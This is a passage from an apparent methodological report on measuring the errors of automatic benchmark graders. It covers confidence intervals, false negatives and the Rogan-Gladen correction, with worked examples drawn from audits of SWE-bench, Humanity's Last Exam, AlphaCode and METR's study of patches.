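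The wider interval is trustworthy to the extent that the questions can be treated as a random sample from a defined population, and benchmark makers seldom choose them that way. They write questions or collect them from exams and code repositories, then discard those that cause trouble. The interval then describes hypothetical questions produced by the same process, which may be less useful to a reader than a firm statement about the 500 real ones. A report should state which of the two intervals it gives, since a reader can't tell from the numbers.

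### Bootstrap and Bayesian intervals

The bootstrap replaces formulas with repeated computation. A program draws 100 labels with replacement from the auditor's 100, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the share of errors. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For 8 errors in 100, this gives about 3% to 14%, which is too low for the same reason as the normal interval. If the auditor found no errors, no resample would contain any, and the interval would again have zero width.

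Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals contained the true value less often than they should in small samples, and Arawjo strongly advises against them for fewer than 100 items. One smoothed variant that Arawjo tested reached its stated coverage on graded scores but became too wide as samples grew. Miller, who focuses on large evaluations, considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. In an audit, for example, there may be no simple formula if the score is a pass@k and the auditor drew whole questions within several strata. Resampling whole questions within each stratum is then reasonable, provided that each stratum contains plenty of errors.

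A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the auditor considers plausible before reading anything, and updates it with the labels. With a uniform prior, which treats every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the updated distribution for x errors in n labels is:

Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x)

For 8 of 100 this is Beta(9, 93), and its middle 95% runs from 4.2% to 15.0%, almost the same as Wilson's interval. But given the prior, the auditor can say there is a 95% probability that the share lies in this range, which a confidence interval does not allow.

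The Bayesian method is most useful when several uncertain quantities must be combined. For the wider population, the auditor can draw φ at random from Beta(9, 93) and p from Beta(401, 101), calculate p(1 − φ), and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results runs from about 67% to 78%. The normal formula gives a higher range, 68.3% to 78.9%, because it doesn't account for the fact that an audit with few errors can underestimate φ by more than it can overestimate it. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with related questions, only a Bayesian model of the groups reached its stated coverage at every sample size.

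Stratified audits show both the appeal of the method and a risk. Earlier, an audit of 50 easy and 50 hard passes found one and seven errors, for a weighted share of 5%. The standard formula for its variance adds up the strata, each with its squared weight and its own correction for a finite list:

variance = Σ (F_h/F)² × φ̂_h(1 − φ̂_h)/n_h × (1 − n_h/F_h)

In stratum h, F_h is the number of passes, n_h is the number of labels and φ̂_h is the observed share. The standard error is 1.6 points. But the easy stratum makes up three quarters of the passes and its sample contains only one error, so a normal interval isn't reliable.

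Drawing a share for each stratum from its own beta distribution avoids that problem. However, a uniform prior has the same effect as adding one wrong and one correct label to each stratum, which here raises the average estimate from 5% to 6.7%. With ten small strata, the prior could outweigh the data. An auditor who uses this method should choose the prior before reading the passes and report how much a different prior would change the result.

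### Intervals for the Minerva counts

The Minerva projection relied on 25 solutions, of which 6 or 10 were false positives, depending on whether minor mistakes count. Substituting the exact limits into that projection, 0.43 × 0.92 + 0.41 × (1 − share), gives:

| False positives in 25 | Share | 95% interval for the share | Projected score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24% | 9% to 45% | 71% | 62% to 77% |
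| 10 | 40% | 21% to 61% | 64% | 55% to 72% |

Both ranges include the published 68% but extend well below it. They treat the 8% for majority-vote answers as exact. If that figure came from about 100 labels, it would contribute a standard error of only 1.2 points, compared with 3.5 or 4.0 from the 25 solutions, so including it would widen the ranges only slightly. Correcting for the finite number of problems with a single passing attempt would not narrow the ranges much either, since 25 is a small part of the 270.

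The calculation assumes that the team drew the 25 at random and that the same share holds for the whole group. If the unsampled problems have fewer false positives, as Lewkowycz and colleagues argue, the true score could be above the range.

Arawjo's evalstats software reports no statistics based on fewer than 15 human labels, so an audit of 25 would narrowly qualify. The Minerva counts show that such an audit still leaves the true score very uncertain. The two readings of the minor mistakes give estimates seven points apart, but the interval around each estimate is 15 to 17 points wide.

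Sampling intervals don't account for disagreement about what counts as an error. Saldivar and Slivinski also graded their 105 certified answers by a lenient standard, which credits an answer that differs from the key if the difference is defensible. All 105 passed, which gives a Wilson interval of 96.5% to 100%. The strict standard gives an interval of 84.5% to 95.4% for the same answers, and the two intervals don't overlap.

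### Three meanings of "at least"

An evaluator who writes that the true accuracy is at least some figure could mean three different things.

A confidence bound is a limit that allows for chance variation in which outputs are sampled. In the worked example, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 52 false positives among the 400 passes. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model answered at least 348 of the 500 questions correctly, or 69.6%. This is slightly higher than the 68.8% at the lower end of the two-sided interval, because the whole 5% risk of error is on one side. The method requires a random sample, and the lower bound on accuracy will be too high in up to 5% of such audits.

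A worst-case bound counts every unread pass as wrong, so it doesn't require a random sample. With 92 answers confirmed correct and 300 passes unread, the bound is 92/500, or 18.4%. The true accuracy cannot be lower than this if the labels are right. The same reasoning applies to unread fails. The worst-case bound is usually too low to be useful unless the auditor has read nearly everything, but it is the only bound available if the auditor chose the passes by hand.

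The case for treating the Minerva figure of 68% as a lower bound is that the team read the solutions they trusted least. This assumes those solutions were no more likely to be correct than the rest. The argument has no confidence level, and a larger sample wouldn't make the assumption any sounder.

The argument also depends on the true share of false positives among the 270 problems, but the team knew only the share among 25 of them. A careful floor would therefore use the upper confidence limit for that share instead of the estimate. With 6 false positives in 25, the one-sided 95% limit is about 42% and the floor is about 63%. With 10, the limit is about 58% and the floor about 57%. The published 68% would hold as a floor with 95% confidence only if the team had found at most three false positives among the 25.

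## Correct answers that the grader rejected

Auditing only the answers that the grader accepted can lower a model's score but can't raise it. The corrected accuracy so far has been p(1 − φ), where p is the reported accuracy and φ is the false-positive share, and it equals p only if every accepted answer was correct. If the grader also rejected correct answers, the corrected figure is too low, and it may be further from the truth than p.

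### The missing term

To complete the correction, the auditor also reads a random sample of the fails. The missed share, ψ, is the number of false negatives divided by the number of fails. Fails make up 1 − p of the outputs, so:

corrected accuracy = p(1 − φ) + (1 − p)ψ

In the worked example, the grader failed 100 of the 500 outputs. Suppose the auditor reads 50 of these and finds 5 correct answers, a missed share of 10%:

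0.80 × 0.92 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.756, or 75.6%

Both rows of the table now rest on labels:

| | Really correct | Really wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | about 368 | about 32 | 400 |
| Fail | about 10 | about 90 | 100 |
| Total | about 378 | about 122 | 500 |

Five wrongly rejected answers in 50 audited fails is a small count, so the exact 95% interval for their share of all fails is wide, from 3.3% to 21.8%. But fails make up only a fifth of the outputs, so counting the wrongly rejected answers as correct would add between 0.7 and 4.4 points to the score.

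If nobody reads a fail, the missed share could be anything from 0 to 100%. At zero the formula gives the earlier 73.6%. At 100% it gives 93.6%, which is the worst-case upper limit. The 20 points between them are simply the share of outputs that failed. (Both limits treat the 8% as exact. With 3.5%, the lower end of its confidence interval, the upper limit rises to 97.2%.)

The full correction raises a score when false negatives outnumber false positives and lowers it when there are fewer of them. In the worked example, 32% of the fails would have to be false negatives to cancel the 32 false positives. For a model that scores 30% with the same false-positive share, false positives are only 2.4% of the outputs while fails are 70%, so false negatives would cancel them at just 3.4% of the fails. Ignoring the fails is therefore riskier on hard benchmarks, where most outputs fail.

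### Partial verification in medicine and law

Doctors who evaluate a diagnostic test have the same problem when confirming the disease takes a biopsy, because they order one after a positive result but seldom after a negative one. Statisticians call this partial verification. A pass corresponds to a positive result and the auditor's label to the biopsy, so 1 − φ corresponds to the test's positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are right.

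*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, an article in the medical journal *BMJ*, explains when such partial checks can be trusted. The predictive values are unbiased if the test result alone determines who gets the biopsy, but not if doctors also consider other information about the patient. Likewise, an auditor can read a quarter of the passes and half of the fails, as long as they choose at random within each group.

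The unequal reading rates bias the estimates of the grader's error rates if the auditor pools the labels. In the worked example, the auditor has read 97 correct outputs, of which the grader passed 92, for a pooled sensitivity (the share of correct outputs that the grader passes) of 94.8%. But each audited pass represents four outputs and each audited fail only two, so the scaled sensitivity is 368/378, or 97.4%. The specificity changes more, from 45/53 (84.9%) in the pooled labels to 90/122 (73.8%) after scaling. Begg and Greenes published this correction for medical tests in 1983. For each test result, it takes the share of verified patients who have the disease and applies that share to all patients with that result.

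Lawyers also check samples of rejected items. In a lawsuit, a company may use software or search terms to separate documents it must hand over from those it can set aside. *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown*, a note from the law firm Hunton, describes the elusion test, in which reviewers read a random sample of the discarded documents and report the fraction that were relevant. This elusion rate is equivalent to the missed share in a benchmark audit, the fraction of rejected answers that were correct.

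In a dispute between the companies O2COOL and Deal Genius, reproduced on FindLaw, a sample of 2,397 of the 590,706 discarded documents contained two relevant ones. That is less than 0.1%, but it projects to about 490 missed documents, with an exact 95% interval from about 60 to 1,780. ACEDS, an association of specialists in legal document review, warns against sampling only the discarded documents, the opposite of the benchmark auditor's mistake of checking only accepted answers. Sampling only the discarded documents can overestimate the share of relevant documents found, so ACEDS recommends sampling the accepted ones too.

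### How often graders reject correct answers

In mathematics, almost all of a grader's errors can be false negatives. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested graders that compare answers by fixed rules, using GPT-4o's judgements as the standard. One of them, the Qwen-Math grader, made essentially no false positives on four datasets but accepted only 86% to 95% of the correct answers. Auditing only the answers it passed would reveal essentially no errors and leave the score too low. If a grader like this accepts 86% of correct answers and reports an accuracy of 43%, the true accuracy is 50%.

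Answers in other subjects vary more in form. *General-Reasoner* (2025) took 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct and found that a rule-based grader accepted only 22.2% of them on average. Some of this disagreement may be Gemini's error, since its judgements are not hand labels. The grader rejected answers most often when they were lists or text. *TinyV* (2025) searched mathematics data for correct answers that a rule-based grader had rejected, and traced most of the rejections to differences in language, formatting and notation.

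A comparison by the company Datacurve suggests that, for code, false negatives can outnumber false positives by almost three to one. Datacurve drew 30 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether the patches solved the problem. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the benchmark's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. If these are shares of all 900 attempts, an auditor who read only the passes would lower the average score by 8.5 points when it should rise by 15.5. Datacurve was promoting its own benchmark, DeepSWE, for which it reported corresponding error rates of 0.3% and 1.1%, and a model supplied the labels, so the exact figures need independent confirmation.

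### OpenAI's two audits of coding benchmarks

OpenAI relied on audits of tasks when it decided to abandon SWE-bench Verified and then SWE-Bench Pro. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the February audit, which covered 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI chose these tasks because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every issue they raised. The reviewers judged 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) to have serious flaws in the tests or the description.

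In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. One task was to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of programs, read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called get_annotation, which the task never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One SymPy task describes a single bug in a function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs. The other seven tasks had miscellaneous problems.

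OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, but OpenAI did not review 362 of the 500 in this audit. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, show how much such selection can matter. They audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks, with Claude and GPT models, and counted a test as flawed only if it rejected an alternative fix that the models had written and run. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those that a small model never solved in eight attempts had a flawed test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved.

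*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's July audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews then covered only the flagged tasks. In one, AI agents investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final judgement, which identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's figure of about 30% lies between the two. Both counts leave out any broken tasks among the 445 that the filter did not flag.

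"Broken" also covers tasks with tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass, which inflates scores. The engineers chose this as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, about 69 tasks, while the agent review put it at 4.1%. The 30% therefore includes some false positives as well as wrongly rejected work.

Models also pass tasks that ought to be impossible. If 249 tasks were broken, a model that failed them all could score at most 65.9%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least 105 of them. Only 69 of the broken tasks had weak tests as their main defect, so at least 36 of the ones it passed had a different main defect. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One was a Django task whose tests required a parameter, edit_only, that the task didn't mention. The model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter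 from a later release.

### Disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic subjects. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for research, estimated that 29 ± 3.7% of the benchmark's text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed literature. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse used its literature-search agent, Crow, and independent experts to examine 321 questions. It reports that about half of the official answers had support in the literature, and roughly another 20% depended on interpretation.

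The normal formula for 321 questions would give a margin of error of 5.0 points, so the published 3.7 must come from some other calculation. The standard for calling an answer wrong matters more than the margin. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* calls the answers "wrong or misleading", but a conflict with a published paper doesn't always prove an answer wrong. The exam's makers later reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and reported expert disagreement of about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question.

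The makers' selection method probably increased the number of wrong answer keys. They kept a question only if leading models failed it, and a model that answers correctly will fail a question with a wrong key. Reviewers also did not have to spend more than five minutes checking the reasoning behind an answer. Wrong keys also appear outside chemistry and biology. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely examined 99 physics questions from the exam and found 16 with an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer. Other questions had several defensible answers. One, on metal fatigue, assumes a limit of 10 million load cycles, although one million is an equally standard choice.

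### Why a share of wrong keys is not a correction

When the answer key is wrong, the grader rejects the right answer and accepts any wrong answer that matches the key. The net effect on a model's score depends on what that model answered, so adding the share of bad questions found in these audits to the reported accuracy doesn't reliably correct it.

Suppose ten of a benchmark's 100 questions have wrong answer keys, and two models each answer 72 of the other 90 correctly. On the ten with wrong keys, Model A usually gives the right answer, while Model B tends to give the answer in the key, perhaps because it learned the same misconception as the question's author or saw the key in its training data.

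| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound questions answered correctly | 72 | 72 |
| Bad questions: right answer, rejected | 8 | 3 |
| Bad questions: wrong answer matching the key, accepted | 1 | 6 |
| Bad questions: other wrong answer, rejected | 1 | 1 |
| Reported accuracy | 73% | 78% |
| True accuracy | 80% | 75% |

Adding ten points would overcorrect Model A and move Model B in the wrong direction. If k is the share of questions with wrong keys, a the share of those that the model answers correctly, and b the share on which it matches the key, then:

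true accuracy = reported accuracy + k(a − b)

The correction is 0.10 × (0.8 − 0.1), or +7 points, for Model A and 0.10 × (0.3 − 0.6), or −3 points, for Model B, which reverses their ranking. Auditing the keys gives only k, so the auditor has to look at each model's outputs to learn a and b.

Tests can also contain wrong answer keys. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an online review of 100 random tasks, describes a task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. Flipt's developers had mistakenly made the condition "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of", and the benchmark copied their tests before they fixed the bug. The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the condition should be true, but the test requires it to be false. A correct patch therefore fails, because passing the test requires reproducing the bug.

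Researchers can measure the effect directly by repairing the questions and running the models again. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) revised 1,143 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, certified 668 as sound and left 689 as uncertain. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.44% to 52.48% on the text-only questions whose wording or answer they had changed, and from 33.35% to 43.3% on the full text-only set. The gain on the full set ranged from just under 8 points for Gemini 3 Pro to about 11 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so no single correction would fit every model.

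GPT-5.2 had already received credit on 14.44% of the faulty questions. The other 85.56% were not all false negatives, because the model still failed almost half of the questions after the repair. Zhang and colleagues found a similar limit when they added missing requirements to the descriptions of coding tasks. The small model succeeded on an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts per task, although adding a single sentence raised one task from zero successes to seven. When they remeasured the tasks they had left unchanged, they found no average gain.

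These reruns estimate how well a model does on better questions, which isn't quite the same as correcting its old score, because a clearer question can help the model find an answer it did not give before. To correct the old score, an auditor still has to read the old outputs.

### METR's check of rejected patches

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) compares automatic grading of pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes to a project, with maintainers' decisions. It assumes that the automatic grader rejected no correct patches, because OpenAI had screened the benchmark for tests that reject valid fixes, and because maintainers who looked at 31 rejected patches for 27 issues found valid work on only one of the 27 issues (3.7%).

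The screening was already weak support when METR published its study on March 10, 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* had identified over-specific tests as a problem in 2024, and three experts had reviewed each task to remove them. But all 82 flawed tasks that OpenAI reported on February 23, 2026 had passed that review.

The check of patches is more relevant, because it concerns outputs and uses the same standard as the rest of the study. It is also very small. The exact 95% interval for 1 in 27 runs from 0.1% to about 19%. The average pass rate implied by METR's published gaps is 57.6%, so about 42.4% of attempts failed. Multiplying by the missed share gives the omitted term:

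| Missed share | Added to the merge rate | Raw gap | Gap adjusted for human patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (assumed) | 0 points | 34.9 points | 24.2 points |
| 3.7% (observed) | 1.6 points | 33.3 points | 21.9 points |
| 19% (upper limit) | 8.1 points | 26.8 points | about 12 points |

The adjusted gap shrinks faster because METR divides the merge rate by 0.68. METR's conclusion that the automatic grader is more lenient than maintainers holds even at the upper limit, but the gap could be half what METR reported. The interval is only a rough guide because the 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check and were not chosen at random.

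In an appendix, METR drops the assumption, applies one pooled error rate to all five models, and gets similar results. Its sample was too small to estimate a rate for each model, but the share of rejected answers that are correct is unlikely to be the same for every model. As models improve, they solve more of the tasks with sound tests, so tasks with faulty tests make up more of their remaining failures. If a model solved every task correctly, only faulty tests would reject its answers, and 100% of its rejected answers would be correct.

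METR's low figure is compatible with OpenAI's high one. OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject a correct solution, while METR counted issues on which a rejected patch was good enough to merge. A patch can fail an unfair test and also contain a real bug, or it can work and still be too untidy for a maintainer. The missed share in METR's sample might have been higher if patches had only needed to work. An auditor should therefore apply the same standard to passes and fails, because a total that mixes the two standards would measure neither how many patches work nor how many could be merged.

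### When the fails can be ignored

An auditor who claims only a lower bound on accuracy, as the Minerva team did, can skip the answers the grader marked wrong. Skipping them also matters little when the reported accuracy is high. At 98%, correcting them can add at most two points.

Whether a rejection is a false negative can depend on what the evaluator wants to measure. If the task is to produce a file that another program can read, a file the program can't read is wrong, even if a person could work out the intended answer. Rejecting the same file would be a false negative if the evaluator wanted to know whether the model could solve the underlying problem.

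In other cases, the auditor needs evidence about how often that grader rejects correct answers from that model. If the auditor checked 50 randomly chosen fails and found no correct answers, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the share of fails that are actually correct would be 5.8%. In the worked example, the omitted term would then be at most 1.2 points.

Comparisons between models need more care, because a grader may misread one model's style far more often than another's. Suppose two models both have a reported accuracy of 80%, and 8% of each model's passed answers are actually wrong. None of the first model's rejected answers are correct, but 40% of the second model's are. An audit of passes alone would give both models an accuracy of 73.6%, although the second model's true accuracy is 81.6%.

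## Using a rate measured on one model for another

The false-positive share depends on the model as well as the grader, so it can change from one model to the next even when the questions and grader stay the same. An evaluator who reuses one model's share to avoid the slow work of reading another hundred answers may end up with a corrected score further from the truth than the reported one.

### Why the share does not carry over

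In the worked example without false negatives, 132 of the 500 outputs were wrong and the grader passed 32 of them, or about 24%. Suppose the same grader marks a weaker model that answers only 100 of the 500 questions correctly. At the same rate, it passes those 100 and about 97 of the 400 wrong answers. The reported accuracy is 197/500, or 39.4%, and the false-positive share is 97/197, or 49%. The grader still accepts wrong answers at the same rate, but the weaker model produces more of them and fewer correct answers.

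Write θ for the true accuracy and r for the strict false-positive rate. If the grader rejects no correct answers:

share = r(1 − θ) / [θ + r(1 − θ)]

The table applies this formula to four models, all with r = 32/132. The last column shows the result of correcting every score with the 8% found in the original audit.

| True accuracy | Reported accuracy | False-positive share | Corrected with a borrowed 8% |
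|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96.2% | 1.3% | 88.5% |
| 73.6% | 80.0% | 8.0% | 73.6% |
| 50% | 62.1% | 19.5% | 57.2% |
| 20% | 39.4% | 49.2% | 36.2% |

Correcting with the borrowed share leaves weak models' scores too high and strong models' scores too low. For the strongest model, the uncorrected score was more accurate than the corrected one. The real power-system audit found a similar pattern, where false positives made up 43% of the passes from the smallest models and 15% of those from the upper group.

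### The Rogan-Gladen correction

An alternative is to carry over the grader's own error rates, in the form of its sensitivity (the share of correct outputs it passes) and specificity (the share of wrong outputs it fails). Every pass is either a correct output or a wrong one that slipped through, so the reported accuracy p is:

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives:

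p = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ + (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for model judges. If the grader rejects no correct answers, the sensitivity is 1 and the formula becomes (p − r)/(1 − r), the special case from the start of the worked example.

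The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a grader that passes right and wrong answers equally often, in which case the score contains no information about accuracy. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the other numbers.

After the auditor also read a sample of fails, the worked example had a sensitivity of 97.4% and a specificity of 73.8%, so J is 0.711. Suppose a second model has a reported accuracy of 40%. The estimator gives:

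(0.40 + 0.738 − 1) / 0.711 = 19.4%

Using the two shares from the first model's audit (8% of passes wrong, 10% of fails correct) would instead give 0.40 × 0.92 + 0.60 × 0.10, or 42.8%. This raises the score from 40%, when an accurate correction would halve it.

The 19.4% has a standard error of about 8 points, however, mostly because the specificity depends on the eight false positives that the auditor found. This uncertainty matters little for a strong model, which gives few wrong answers, but a great deal for a weak one. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of whether the items that models recommend exist in a catalogue, is an extreme case. For the film catalogue MovieLens, the specificity rested on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

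The same grader can inflate some scores and deflate others. Lee and colleagues show that its two kinds of error cancel when the true accuracy equals:

(1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

The reported accuracy is too high below this point and too low above it. In the worked example the point is about 91%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether two reviewers had made the same criticism of a paper. There the point is about 20%, because the sensitivity was 87.1% and the specificity 96.8%. Pairs of AI reviewers had a raw rate of around 20%, so the correction changed it by less than a percentage point. A raw rate of 5%, at the low end for pairs that included a human, becomes about 2%.

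These rates can be used for a new model only if the grader accepts the same fraction of its wrong answers, and rejects the same fraction of its correct ones, as it did for the old model. The new model may still be much better or worse than the old one.

Hiding the model's name from the grader doesn't guarantee that wrong programs will be accepted at the same rate for every model. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks have good tests, which accept 5% of wrong programs, and the other half have poor tests, which accept 45%. If one model's wrong programs were split evenly between the two halves, the tests would accept 25% of them. If 80% of another model's wrong programs were on the poorly tested tasks, the same tests would accept 37%.

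### AlphaCode and the number of attempts

Some early hand audits of code show how much the share can vary. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) presented a system for solving programming-competition problems. They worried that existing benchmarks had too few tests, so they picked 50 random problems that a one-billion-parameter model had solved in each benchmark and read one passing solution to each.

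| Benchmark | Attempts per problem | Tests per problem | False-positive share | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 200 | 7.8 | 30% | – |
| APPS | 10,000 | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| CodeContests, original | 1,000,000 | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, improved | 1,000,000 | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

CodeContests was the team's own benchmark. To add tests, they randomly altered existing test inputs, for instance by raising a number or swapping characters, and kept a new input only if 30 correct programs all gave the same output for it. They also dropped problems that still had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, and problems whose tests all had the same expected output, since a program that always printed that output would pass. The drop from 62% to 4% therefore reflects a change in the problems as well as the tests.

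False positives fell from 31 of 50 to 2 of 50. The exact 95% interval for the second figure runs from 0.5% to 13.7%, so the improvement is clear but the remaining share is not precisely known. The second figure also ignores speed. Competitions impose time limits, and with those included, 46% of the passing solutions should still have failed.

Li and colleagues note that fewer attempts and easier problems both tend to lower the share. The 30% for HumanEval came from 200 attempts at simple problems, so it is not directly comparable with the 62% for CodeContests. The 4% came from auditing solutions by a smaller model that made a million attempts per problem. It is therefore probably too high for AlphaCode's best result, in which the system solved 34.2% of a set of problems held out from its training, with at most ten submissions each.

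In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) explained why the number of attempts matters in resampling, where a model keeps trying until one of its solutions passes. They collected at least 200 attempts per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, another set of short programming tasks, from models of very different strength. They then ran the solutions that passed the original tests on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which have far more tests, and counted those that failed as false positives. Nobody labelled the solutions by hand, so the count leaves out any incorrect solution that also passes the larger test suites.

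Weaker models had a larger share of false positives, and the share grew with the number of attempts. It grew steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but gradually for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

They explain the general mechanism with a simplified version of Llama 3.1 8B. The model solves easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, 87% of the time, and solves the remaining hard tasks 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of the wrong ones. On the first attempt, about 16% of passes are false positives. If the model keeps trying until every task has a pass, the share rises to 28%. It rises because 63% of passes on hard tasks are wrong, and with enough attempts every hard task gets a pass, just as every easy one does.

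The Rogan-Gladen estimator doesn't solve this problem. After unlimited resampling the reported accuracy is 100%, and the formula returns (1 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), which is also 100%, but the true figure is 72%. The 25% error rate was measured on single attempts, whereas resampling discards every output the grader rejects, so the grader has accepted every wrong program that remains. An error rate measured on single attempts therefore can't correct a pass@k score, even for the same model.

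Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models produce more false positives because they understand the tasks less well. That may be true, but it isn't needed to explain their result, because a weaker model has a larger share of false positives even when the grader treats every model's wrong answers alike (see the first table in this section). Stroebl and colleagues also report that a subset of tasks with poor tests accounts for most of the effect, which is a reason to doubt that one strict rate fits all models.

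### Differences between models in mathematics

How repeated attempts are scored has a similar effect in mathematics. Wang and colleagues compared pass@N (another name for pass@k) with best-of-N, which submits only the attempt that a separate scoring model rates highest. They used 90 AIME competition problems and had people check the reasoning. Judged by final answers, Qwen2.5-Math-72B did much better on pass@N than on best-of-N. The hand check removed a good part of that gap, because pass@N had a substantially higher share of false positives. An evaluator who measured the false-positive rate on best-of-N answers and applied it to pass@N would correct the pass@N score too little.

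On the same problems, the general-purpose Llama models had a higher share than the Qwen models built for mathematics. Model size did not predict the share, since a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower share than a Llama model with 70 billion. The researchers attribute this to the Llama model's logical errors and skipped steps. Because they count skipped steps as flaws, part of the difference may come from how the two models write.

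*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* reports large differences between leading models, but on 32 questions chosen to provoke false positives. All of a baseline model's right answers to these questions had rested on unsound reasoning. The paper gives the results for four stronger models as fractions, whose denominators appear to be the number of questions each model answered correctly. The last two columns are based on that interpretation.

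| Model | Right final answers | False positives | Share | Questions without a sound solution | Strict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 | 13.8% | 7 | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 29.6% | 13 | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 11 | 42.3% | 17 | 65% |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48.0% | 19 | 63% |

None of these shares is an estimate for a whole benchmark, where most questions are less tricky, so there is no basis for correcting GPT-5's score on an ordinary mathematics test by 13.8%. The table is still useful for comparing models. The shares differ by a factor of more than three while the strict rates are nearly the same, which is the pattern the Rogan-Gladen estimator requires. With so few questions, this could be chance. The exact 95% interval for 4 of 7 runs from 18% to 90%.

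Another experiment in the paper suits the estimator less well. The researchers trained one version of the small model Qwen3-4B to produce right final answers and another to produce sound reasoning. They gave each version 1,024 attempts at every problem from AIME 2024 and had Gemini 2.5 Pro check the reasoning. The first version's reported pass@1024 was 57.9%, which fell to 26.7% after the check. The second version's fell from 83.9% to 62.6%.

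Suppose an evaluator had checked only the first version. Its false-positive share was 54%, and applying that share to the second version would give an accuracy of 39%, which is 24 points too low. Its strict rate was 43%, meaning that 43% of the problems it could not solve soundly passed anyway. Applying that rate to the second version would give 72%, which is 9 points too high. The strict rate is the better one to carry over here, but the result is still wrong because the second version's strict rate was 57%.

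### The dispute over shared calibration

When a model acts as judge, the labelled outputs used to measure its error rates are called a calibration set. Labels are expensive, so evaluators would like to use one set for many models. Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about whether they can.

In a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Lee and colleagues argue that the Rogan-Gladen estimator still works when true accuracy differs between the calibration set and the outputs being scored. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a passed answer is correct depends on how many answers were correct overall, so both the false-positive share and the missed share change with accuracy. The chance that a correct answer passes need not change. They assume only that this chance, and the chance that a wrong answer passes, are the same in both sets.

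One simulation uses a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. The outputs being scored have an accuracy of 50%, and the calibration set's accuracy varies from 25% to 75%. When the calibration set is 75% correct, 10% of its passes are wrong and 30% of its fails are correct. The judge passes 60% of the outputs being scored, so the share-based formula gives 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 66%. When the calibration set is 25% correct, the formula gives 32%. The Rogan-Gladen estimator gives the true accuracy in both cases, (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 50%. Prediction-powered inference, another way to combine human labels with automatic grades, is also biased when its labels come from a set with a different accuracy.

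The simulated judge is built to have the same error rates in both sets, so the simulation can't show how often real judges meet that condition. Lee and colleagues also tested the estimator on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' replies. They split those votes at random into a calibration set and a test set, so the experiment didn't test using one model's rates for another.

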